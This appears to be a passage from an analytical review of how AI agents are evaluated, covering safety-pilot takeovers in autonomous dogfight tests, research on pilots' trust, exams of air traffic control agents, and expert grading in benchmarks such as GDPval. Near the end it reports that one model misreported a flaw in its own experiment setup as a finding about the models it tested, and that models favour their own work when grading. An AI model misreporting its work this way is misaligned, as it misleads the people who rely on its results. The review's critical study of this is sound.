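Kohler writes that the test pilots "did not have to activate the safety switch" during the dogfights. The automatic system could still have disconnected an agent, and no count of safety trips seems to be public. A pilot could truthfully report not using the switch whether the agent had tripped the system ten times or never come near a limit. A count of takeovers is useful only if the team records why each one happened, because a takeover may simply end the test. In Have Remy, the crew took over at the end of every run, whether the agent had evaded the missile or exceeded a limit. In one of the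 Guardrails tests, the pilot took over just to conclude the experiment.

Even a complete record of safety pilot takeovers would not show that an agent fights well. An agent that flew gently and predictably could lose every dogfight without giving the safety pilot a reason to take over. Win rates would help rule this out, but they are classified. The only public assessment is Valpiani's statement that the agents "performed well in general", and he was the commandant of the school that ran the tests.

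Others also had something at stake. Kohler's article announced that the ACE team had been a finalist for the Collier Trophy, a major aviation prize. DARPA wanted to pass its work on to larger programs, the Air Force was planning to buy more than a thousand autonomous aircraft, and Lockheed Martin was promoting its own agents. Such interests are more likely to affect what gets published than to produce false statements. For example, readers learn about the 27 intercepts but not about any failed attempts there may have been.

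The flights support a narrower claim quite well, that a team using tested automatic limits, safety pilots and a careful order of tests flew rapidly changing AI agents close to another aircraft without anyone being hurt. The safeguards may be the main reason for that. The programs could help outsiders find out, without revealing who won, by publishing the number of safety trips at each stage of the build-up, the limit that caused each one, and the number of runs in which the agent could have caused one.

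## Studies of pilots' trust in AI agents

DARPA wanted ACE to change the fighter pilot's job as well as automate dogfighting. According to DARPA's program page, *ACE*, the pilot would command a wider mission and choose targets and weapons, while software manoeuvred his own aircraft and the uncrewed ones flying with it. A pilot who doesn't trust the software will keep watching it and neglect the mission, while one who trusts it too much may not notice that it is about to crash his aircraft. DARPA therefore planned to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust while other teams worked on the agents.

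There was also too little flying to judge the agents by their record alone. Javorsek (2022), a colonel who managed ACE in its early years, notes in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* that self-driving car companies track miles per disengagement, the average distance between human takeovers. He cites an estimate that a car would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The Air Force had one suitable aircraft and very few flight hours. Javorsek describes one method then under study, which was to give the pilot a second task and measure how he divided his attention.

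He even expected trust to help decide which agent was best, saying in Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) that a live contest between two contractors would show whose agent won and whose agent pilots could rely on. This assumes that a pilot's trust is evidence about the agent as well as about the pilot.

### Trust and trustworthiness

SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase of ACE's trust research. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), the company defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how well the agent performs in a given situation, and people can misjudge it. Too much trust leads people to leave a job to the agent when they shouldn't (misuse), and too little leads them not to use it when they should (disuse). Calibrating trust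 means adjusting it to make both errors as rare as possible.

Taylor borrows a test for miscalibrated trust from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It compares the agent's real chance of success at a task, P(auto), with the user's estimate of that chance, P(trust), and with the user's own chance of success by hand, P(man). The user over-trusts the agent if

P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto),

and under-trusts it if

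P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto).

Suppose a pilot wins 60% of fights from a certain starting position. If he thinks the agent wins 70% and it really wins 50%, he will hand over a fight he should have flown himself. If he thinks it wins 50% and it really wins 70%, he will keep a fight he should have handed over. But if he thinks it wins 95% and it really wins 65%, the test does not detect his overestimate, because handing over is still the right choice.

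This is good enough for a pilot deciding who should fly, but an evaluator needs pilots' trust to vary with the agent's actual reliability. If a pilot expects 95% reliability from both a 65% reliable agent and a 90% reliable one, the pilot's trust doesn't help the evaluator choose between them.

### What researchers measure

The simplest way to measure pilots' trust is to ask them about it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used two standard questionnaires in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. People respond to six statements about automation in general before they start, then to twelve about the system they have just used. Pilots cannot fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so the answers depend on memory.

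Researchers can instead watch what the pilot does. They note how often and how early he takes over, on the theory that a distrustful pilot won't wait to see whether the agent recovers. They also record his eye movements, since a pilot who keeps looking up from his own task to check on the agent presumably doubts it. These measures track trust from moment to moment, but a pilot may also take over because the ground is close, or look up because he has finished his task.

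Physiological signals, such as heart rate and sweating, are harder still to interpret. Ranes and colleagues left them out of their analysis because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. In a dogfight, g forces alone can raise a pilot's heart rate. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) set out to find how a pilot's workload while an AI flies changes with factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. If workload climbs whenever the opponent gets close, a high reading at that moment is weak evidence of distrust.

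### ACE's experiments in trainer jets and simulators

Most of ACE's trust flights used two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which had fitted the cockpits with sensors. According to *Automating Flight Control*, an article on the program, a safety pilot carried out the AI's control inputs. This let pilots experience an agent's manoeuvres without connecting unproven software to the controls, but it also meant that they were trusting an agent whose commands all passed through a human.

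The main published experiment is by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Nine pilots took part in nine short combat scenarios in live flight. In each, the pilot worked on a mission manager's task while monitoring an agent that controlled his aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded his eye movements, workload and task performance. They identified three possible indicators of trust that a computer could calculate during flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much he cross-checked it, and his workload. They used traditional questionnaires to validate the indicators.

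This is decent evidence that the instruments and the questionnaires measured something in common. It doesn't show whether the pilots were right to trust the agent, and Highland and colleagues left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. The pilots were also an unusual group, drawn from the Test Pilot School, which funded the research and trains people to look for faults.

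SoarTech tried to improve trust through the pilot's display. In a virtual reality simulator, the pilot saw the agent's assessment of its position (offensive, neutral or defensive) and its estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds. A third indicator, meant to warn of upcoming hard turns, was not fully working. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and Taylor concluded that it was useful only if it was reliable. He also warned that a display could damage trust even when the agent performed well. Pilots' trust ratings of two agents with different displays would therefore partly reflect the displays.

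Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) describes the next step as comparing pilots' trust with what the agents could do. In late January 2023, the Test Pilot School hosted a Trust Capstone, which used simulators to measure what DARPA called "pilot-agent alignment", presumably how closely the agent's flying matched what the pilot wanted or expected. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. The Capstone's results and number of participants do not appear to be public, so nobody outside the program can tell whether it compared pilots' trust with the agents' abilities.

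A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, did report results. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to be in control. On some runs, a system helped the pilots divide their attention between the agent and their own work. When they had this help, the pilots did the tasks better, reported a lower workload and trusted the agent more. This is good news for cockpit designers, but evaluators can't assume that higher trust means a better agent, because changing the pilots' equipment was enough to raise it.

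### Two hundred hours in a light aircraft

The longest record of flying comes from Ribbit, a Canadian company that automated a two-seat Challenger 2 light aircraft. The aircraft could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from flights they had worked on, then estimated how much they had trusted the automation at each moment, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust).

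The pilots also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust they needed to leave the automation alone. A pilot intervenes when the threshold rises above his trust. Suppose his trust stays at 0.7 throughout a flight, while the threshold is 0.2 on the taxiway and 0.8 just before touchdown. He will take over on landing. Takeovers therefore depend on the danger and difficulty of the moment as well as on trust.

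In the reconstructed flights, most of the change was in the threshold. It was low during taxiing, but pilots sometimes got impatient and taxied by hand because the automation braked and accelerated more gently than they would have. The engineers thought the system was taxiing as it should. The threshold rose during take-off, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot grew tense and trusted the automation less, even when the movement was safe. The threshold was highest on landing.

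Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the automation always held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride. The one exception was when the team had to rock the aircraft back and forth at increasing frequencies to measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew it had finer control.

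These are plausible observations, but the trust curves are weak evidence for them. Nobody recorded trust during the flights, so the participants inferred it up to several years later, partly from the number and timing of disengagements and from cautious body language on the videos. The study then uses the curves to explain why pilots disengaged, which is close to circular, because a pilot who sees himself grab the controls will naturally conclude that his trust had fallen below the threshold. The participants also knew how the flights had ended when they estimated their trust. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. The published curves are samples from normal flights, so they can't show how trust recovers after a serious failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust afterwards, and say that factor-based models like theirs can't yet make detailed, quantitative predictions.

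### When the automated pilot fails without warning

Failures did occur in a Georgia Tech simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Twenty-eight people who were not pilots flew in a simulated surveillance aircraft with an automated pilot. They had to classify ships along a coast while keeping the aircraft out of range of armed ones. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around the armed ships. In the other, it avoided them by itself.

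The second version greatly reduced damage when there were many ships. But it occasionally found no safe path and flew into range of an enemy ship without warning the participant. The aircraft then took damage unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. In interviews, participants who had experienced this failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards. Most participants would have let it handle general navigation in real life but were reluctant to let it fly precisely near enemy ships.

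The participants' trust moved in the right direction, and they distinguished between tasks, as an evaluator would hope. But they adjusted their trust only after a failure had done damage, and the study didn't check whether they adjusted it by the right amount. A person who sees one failure can't tell whether such failures are rare or common.

The eye-tracking results cast doubt on gaze as a measure of trust, because looking at a screen is not the same as understanding it. Participants looked at the control station just as much when the automated pilot followed the fixed pattern as when it avoided ships by itself. Yet when there were many ships, about 70% of participants passed a question on what was going on around them in the fixed-pattern version, compared with 44% in the other. Some of that gap may come from the questions. In the fixed-pattern version, participants had to say how many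 ships of one colour had appeared. In the other, they had to say which quarter of the search area had been emptiest, which may be harder to remember.

### A test pilot becomes a supervisor

In autumn 2025, Maj. Greg Search became the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recalls that the hardest part was the single keystroke that turned him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". Test pilots learn to stop when a machine does something unexpected, but an agent's unexpected action may be correct, and people buy agents because they can improvise.

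The first live task was easy by human standards. The agent had to hold a height and speed and stay inside an area on the map, choosing for itself which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search commanded a heading that the team had planned before the flight, to reduce the risk of a collision with another aircraft. An analyst can infer little about his general opinion of the agent from a takeover like this, because anyone in his position would probably have used the planned response.

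Search also explains why trust earned on one task may not carry over to the next. People assume that tasks they find similar are similar for the agent. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot adjusts without much thought, while an agent trained on rectangular areas may struggle with the new shape. He wants the Air Force to classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent and use simulators to measure its reliability on each, so that operators can rely on probabilities instead of intuition.

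His article is one pilot's testimony in support of a manual he wants the Air Force to write, and he gives no figures. It is useful mainly because he had the job that the experiments simulate. He believes existing guidance doesn't teach operators to tell whether an agent's surprising behavior is clever or a malfunction. If they can't tell, their trust can't match the agent's reliability very closely.

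### Whether trust can stand in for evaluation

The best argument for trust ratings is that an agent's value depends on how people use it. Pilots get no benefit from a reliable agent if they switch it off, and an unreliable agent is more dangerous when they don't check it. If ratings predicted this behaviour, that alone would make them worth collecting. Highland's experiment suggests that they might, because questionnaire answers agreed with behaviour.

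The Army study by Ranes and colleagues suggests the opposite. Seventeen aviators did four five-minute trials on a computer, each with four simultaneous tasks such as tracking a target and answering the radio. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% in the rest. Neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation, and they used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than the other tasks, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high.

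That last result may have been sensible. Using the automation improved the aviators' scores, so even the worse version was probably better than doing four tasks at once by hand. By the test in Taylor's slides, a user should hand over to any agent that is better than he is, by whatever margin. The study also had only 17 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation between trust and use only if it is about 0.63 or stronger, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. They don't report whether the aviators gave the 90% version higher trust scores, which is the comparison an evaluator would most want.

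Trust ratings may also mostly reflect exposure and familiarity. Ribbit's crew came to trust the automation during long, uneventful cruises, and their earlier experience with ordinary autopilots probably helped. Exposure justifies some trust, because every good flight is evidence of reliability. But a pilot who flies 20 times with an agent that fails on average once in 50 flights has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it fail, and may trust it as much as a perfect one. The Army study complicates this explanation, since aviators who often used automation in daily life did not trust the test system more. Those who were generally inclined to trust automation did, so the ratings varied with the raters' own dispositions.

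Whether a system flies as a pilot would can matter as much to trust as the pilot's familiarity with it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in an automatic ground-avoidance system depended on whether training had demonstrated its reliability, whether it avoided activating needlessly, and whether its escape manoeuvres resembled those a pilot would choose. The last factor would count against an agent like the one in Have Remy that turned left by rolling right, even if its turn was the better one.

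Pilots' trust in one agent may also depend on the other agents working alongside it. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones, some of them unreliable. Making the drones different types had no apparent effect on the pilots' trust, but the researchers suspected that the scenario gave the pilots too little reason to tell the types apart. Until this is settled, evaluators who compare several agents in one session should guard against a bad agent lowering the ratings of the others.

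An experiment could separate the effects of reliability and exposure on trust by giving pilots equal time with two agents that look alike but fail at different, known rates. The experimenters would vary which agent pilots used first, and would let another group spend longer with the worse agent. They could collect predictions that can be checked against results, as in Cooke's method, instead of trust ratings. If a pilot predicts that each agent will meet the standard on 18 of its next 20 landings, but one meets it on 19 and the other on 13, his trust doesn't help him tell which agent is better.

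To score those predictions, however, the experimenters have to measure the agents' reliability themselves, and then they no longer need the pilots' trust to evaluate these agents on these tasks. Trust could still be useful where reliability is too expensive or dangerous to measure, if the same pilots had already made accurate predictions on similar tasks. But tasks that look similar to a pilot can be quite different for the agent, as with Search's patrol area.

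## Expert examiners grading AI agents against professional standards

An evaluator can ask experts to examine an AI agent as they would a trainee, instead of asking how far they trust it. Licensed professions already have syllabuses, examiners and written standards for examining trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird put two agents through part of the exam for new British air traffic controllers. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which trains and employs controllers.

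### The basic course, adapted for machines

Trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Controlling means giving effective instructions, such as turning one aircraft so that another can climb. Coordination means agreeing with the neighbouring sector where and at what height each aircraft will cross, and then delivering it there.

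The course requirements come from UK regulations, so the agents' developers couldn't write a standard to suit their own work. But the project did choose which requirements to apply. Over a year, in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team cut the course down to what it calls Machine Basic Training, which covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It leaves out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. It also leaves out communication, because the agents send instructions straight to the simulator.

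The team also dropped some objectives that would have complicated the engineering and weren't central to keeping aircraft apart. Agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance, so an agent only has to fulfil them. Testers can switch off the wind if an agent can't cope with it. A "satisfactory" agent has therefore shown less than a satisfactory trainee, and two agents' grades are comparable only if both faced the same wind.

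Agents can practise on the course's training exercises as often as their developers like. The exam uses three other half-hour exercises, which the college also withholds from its human trainees. An instructor, briefed on what is out of scope, watches the agent and writes a report that grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. "Mostly" allows minor errors, and "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern.

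A separate certified assessor then reads the three reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no pass mark, but an agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass. The assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved" and treats a repeated flaw much more seriously than an isolated slip. This method avoids averaging ordinal grades, but it leaves the verdict to one person's judgement.

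To check that its simulator reproduced the college's exam, the team replayed the instructions from 46 trainee runs and compared the aircraft's paths with the college's records. On average, the paths differed by about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and by less than 40 feet in height. Instructors had advised that errors of up to 2.5 miles or 500 feet were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft exceeded those limits, and the team inspected them by hand.

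### How closely the instructors agreed

For the reliability test, college instructors watched replays of 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each scenario. Carvell and colleagues report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

Spearman's rho measures whether two raters put the same performances in the same order. It is 1 if their orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* runs and no ties, it is

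ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks that a run received. Suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same runs 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48 ÷ 120, or 0.6. These two instructors agree on which three runs were best and which two were worst, but not on the order within either group. The Bluebird instructors' average agreement was about this good.

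Kendall's W covers all the raters at once. The analyst adds up the ranks that each run received and compares the spread of these totals with the largest spread possible. If *m* instructors rank *n* runs and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking. If seven instructors ranked at random, W would still average about 0.14, because it can't be negative.

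The two figures give nearly the same information, because without ties the mean rho equals (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1). With seven instructors (m = 7), a W of 0.64 gives a mean rho of 0.58. The team also shuffled the instructors' scores many times to measure how much agreement would arise by chance, and the real figures were far above the shuffled ones.

Rank statistics don't detect whether one instructor grades more harshly than another. If an instructor marked every run one grade lower than a colleague did, the rho between them would still be 1. The team also calculated intraclass correlations, which can reflect such differences, and says the results were similar but doesn't give the numbers.

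An agreement of 0.59 is rather low for a single examiner but adequate for a panel whose grades are averaged. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* raters as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where *r* is the typical correlation between two of them. With *r* at 0.59, the reliability would be about 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven. In the agents' actual exam, one instructor seems to have graded each run, so a second instructor's grade for each would have been useful.

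The most useful result for evaluators of AI agents is that instructors graded machines about as consistently as they graded people. The instructors had learned to judge trainees, so software might easily have confused them. Consistent grades can still be biased if the instructors share a preference, and Carvell and colleagues don't say whether the instructors knew which runs were human.

### Hawk, Falcon and the written feedback

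The team examined two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, in January 2025. Hawk follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts, discussing its training exercises with instructors and studying the course materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each aircraft's planned route and heights, searching for the most efficient plan that meets the requirements. After the January examination, Hawk's developers revised it, and the team examined it again in August. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory each time.

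| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. Hawk's improvement followed the assessor's comments quite closely. In January, three aircraft missed their exit heights, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors. Hawk hadn't tried circling that aircraft to give it time to reach the right height. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height. The assessor's first comments on planning were that Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture. Its developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and early positioning was listed in the second assessment as a reason for the better grade.

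The developers couldn't have known to do this from the grades alone. But the study describes only one set of three exam exercises. If Hawk faced the same ones in August, after its developers had read detailed comments on how it handled them, some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic. Testing it on new exercises would have shown whether it did.

### Keeping aircraft apart and failing on safety

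The course requires aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon never broke this rule in its exam, and the assessor still failed it on safety. Hawk also kept its aircraft separated, but the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation.

A controller has ensured separation if the aircraft will stay apart even if nobody gives another instruction. Suppose one aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000, and another will cross its path at 32,000. The controller could approve the whole climb and plan to turn the second aircraft in two minutes. This works unless the radio is busy or the pilot is slow to respond. It is safer to approve a climb only to 31,000 feet until the two aircraft have passed each other. If nothing goes wrong, both approaches keep the aircraft apart, and a program that counts losses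 of separation gives them the same score.

Here the examiners could judge something the outcome didn't show because they watched every instruction. A test pilot does the same when he reports how hard he worked for a good landing. The college's existing definition of ensured separation also helped, because the examiners weren't relying on a feeling that the traffic looked risky.

Once experts have put such a standard into words, a program can check much of it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes another Bluebird agent, Mallard, which simulates its plans before acting on them. Among other things, it checks whether aircraft would stay apart despite wind changes, late pilot responses and 15 minutes without further instructions. An evaluator could run the same simulation after each of Falcon's instructions and count how many left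 aircraft at risk of getting too close to each other. The examiners would then have more time to look for faults that nobody has defined yet.

### Whether examiners favour familiar technique

In the January exam, Hawk got better marks than Falcon for controlling, although both were unsatisfactory overall. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's better marks to its use of techniques that came from experts, which the expert examiners recognised. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

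Examiners have good reasons to want recognisable behaviour from an agent. A supervising controller has to see what it is trying to do and may have to take over its traffic at short notice, pilots have to follow its instructions, and neighbouring controllers have to anticipate what it will send them. Kent and colleagues note that optimised paths often look erratic to controllers and can be hard to express in standard radio phrases. Some agents that learn by trial and error make constant small changes of heading or speed, and a pilot would have to hear, confirm and carry out each one. Odd solutions like these are riskier or more laborious for the people involved, even if the simulated aircraft never come close to each other.

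A standard manoeuvre can still be unsafe. Kent and colleagues point out that rules-based agents generally assume that the usual manoeuvre for a given pattern of traffic will work. In complicated traffic, it may solve one conflict but cause a worse one further along, and an examiner could approve of how it solved the first. Standard technique also reflects the limits of human memory and attention. A manoeuvre that a trainee should never try may be sound for a computer that can recalculate every path every few seconds. The agent's unfamiliar turn in Have Remy may be an example.

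The comparison between Hawk and Falcon is also somewhat circular, because instructors helped shape Hawk's rules and instructors then graded the result. But the instructors gave Falcon credit where the standard was a plain outcome. Falcon's designers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions, and Falcon earned the only satisfactory grade in the first round, for coordination. Familiarity probably matters most for a competency like controlling, where the standard describes how to do the job.

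Whether an unfamiliar technique deserves a lower mark depends largely on whether people will have to work with the agent. Evaluators could run two experiments to test whether Falcon deserved its lower marks. In the first, controllers would take over partway through runs by Hawk and Falcon, as in NASA's proposed evaluations of automation, and rate how hard it was to continue. In the second, the team would repeat both agents' runs with late pilots and failed radios. The lower marks would be justified if controllers found Falcon's traffic harder to take over or if its plans failed more often than Hawk's. Otherwise, the marks would mostly reflect the examiners' taste.

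### Professionals who compare finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of expert grading for software agents. Professionals from 44 occupations devised tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment client. Other experts in each occupation compared unlabelled results from an AI model and a human professional, and chose the better one. The main results cover 220 tasks. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three experts graded each attempt.

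Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If they had only two options and used them equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, and kappa would be (71 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.42. They could also declare a tie, so 0.42 is only a rough estimate. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

But that small gap makes the automated grader look better than it is. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties and graders make independent mistakes, then experts who agree with each other 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. Running it three times wouldn't help much if it made the same mistakes each time. Patwardhan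 and colleagues recommend human grading, offer the automated version as a cheaper proxy, and warn that models often favour their own responses.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so an expert with a favourite model could sometimes have recognised it.

Experts may also prefer work that merely looks professional. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, complain that little is known about what encourages GDPval's graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging superficial features. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work, especially its layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from corrected mistakes, and clients care about layout too. But the gain shows that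 a win rate combines several qualities, so the graders' written reasons matter.

A win rate also treats all losses alike. In *GDPval*'s appendix, other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated how serious each failure was. They most often judged the work usable but worse than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as an incorrect diagnosis. In 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version. An evaluator deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised would learn more from the share of catastrophic failures than from the overall win rate.

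### Checklists and overall judgements

Experts can agree much more closely when they are told exactly what to look for. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, contains 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, scans, maps and charts. For each task, an expert wrote a checklist, averaging 71 items, most with an explanation of the correct answer. Three experts who didn't know which model had done the work then marked 50 results, passing or failing each item.

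The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of these judgements. An automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%, with a kappa of 0.91. The grader could open files, view pages and inspect spreadsheet formulas. Unlike the experts, it didn't receive the task's input files, because the checklist already stated the expected values. Singh and colleagues used a grader from OpenAI to avoid bias towards Google's model.

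| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two results is better | 71% | 66% |
| MKA | Whether a result meets each listed requirement | 99.8% | 96.2% |

MKA's checklists left its experts little to disagree about, so the 99.8% agreement doesn't show that they were better judges. The study kept only the more important items, which concerned facts, quantities and structure, and removed some redundant items that results had passed. An item that gives the correct value and the permitted error is easy to grade consistently, like a touchdown limit of 10 feet from the centreline. The judgement went into the checklist, which one expert wrote and a second reviewed. Two experts writing separate checklists for the same task might have chosen quite different items, and the 99.8% doesn't measure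 that.

Automated graders do less well on some other work. *PaperBench*, which has agents replicate AI research papers, tested automated judges against the grades of human experts. The best judge got an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean it made no mistakes. That judge was an older model than MKA's grader and assessed a different kind of work, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show how much automated grading has improved.

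### Two models that tied on the benchmarks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested agents on five kinds of work it does regularly, including graphic design and planning research. Graders marked the results against the criteria an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues still count that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks from an employee.

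The next month, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

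The index and the hand grading can both be right, because they measure different things. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have passed the experiment. A flight test engineer would call the missing answers an instrument fault, and should explain them before drawing any conclusion.

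Hong and colleagues also describe a chart by Fable 5.1 that contained too much information to communicate well, although the model had seen many examples of Epoch's style. In the November tests, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful about letting a model grade itself.

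The 17-point gap is uncertain because the comparison covered few kinds of task. If the gap between two models varied across kinds of task with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over five kinds would have a 95% margin of about 19 points. Hong and colleagues' October summary also doesn't report how closely the graders agreed. Epoch's staff know best what Epoch needs, but they may also prefer a model whose habits resemble their own.

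Other evaluators have ranked the same models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they considered it bad at software engineering. The Epoch result is therefore good evidence that models tied on an index can differ greatly on particular work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is generally the better worker. A company choosing between the two would do best to grade them on its own tasks.

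### What expert grading costs

RAND names costly human grading as one of the usual bottlenecks in evaluating models on open-ended tasks. In GDPval, an expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. With nine comparisons for each of seven models on each of 220 tasks, there were 13,860 comparisons in total. Later comparisons were quicker, but the average was still more than an hour, so the grading would have taken at least 13,860 hours and cost more than $650,000. The true cost was probably higher, because experienced professionals usually earn more than the median.

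MKA's experts did most of the human work at the start, spending three to eight hours per task (600 to 1,600 hours for all 200) collecting the files, solving the task and writing the checklist. The automated grader could then mark each new model with little further human effort. This approach suits a benchmark that many developers will use, but the checklist can only catch faults that its writer expected.

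Project Bluebird used an existing NATS course, so it didn't have to invent a standard. The reliability test required at least 66 hours of watching, since seven or more instructors each graded 19 half-hour runs. After that, examining one agent took only an hour and a half of watching, plus the time to write and review the reports, so the team could easily add two more instructors for each run.

### Flight-test safeguards in these studies

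Bluebird, GDPval and MKA all used some of the precautions that flight testers take with pilots' ratings, but none used all of them.

| Safeguard | Project Bluebird | GDPval | MKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Competencies and grades, but no pass mark | The task request, with no separate limits for the experts | A checklist with expected values |
| Graders blind to who did the work | Not stated | Yes, though style could reveal the model | Yes |
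| Written reasons | For each competency | For each choice | For each item |
| Several graders for the same work | In the reliability test | Yes | Yes |
| Graders saw the agent at work | Yes | No, only the result | No, only the result |

The last row matters most for safety. GDPval's and MKA's experts saw only the result and not the steps that led to it, while Bluebird's instructors could notice unsafe instructions during the run. An evaluator of software agents could give experts the log as well as the result, although reading it would add to the cost.

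Bluebird's reliability test also didn't have instructors unknowingly grade the same run twice, so the team can't separate lasting differences between instructors from each instructor's own inconsistency. Recordings would make such repeats simple to arrange, though an instructor might recognise a run he had seen recently.

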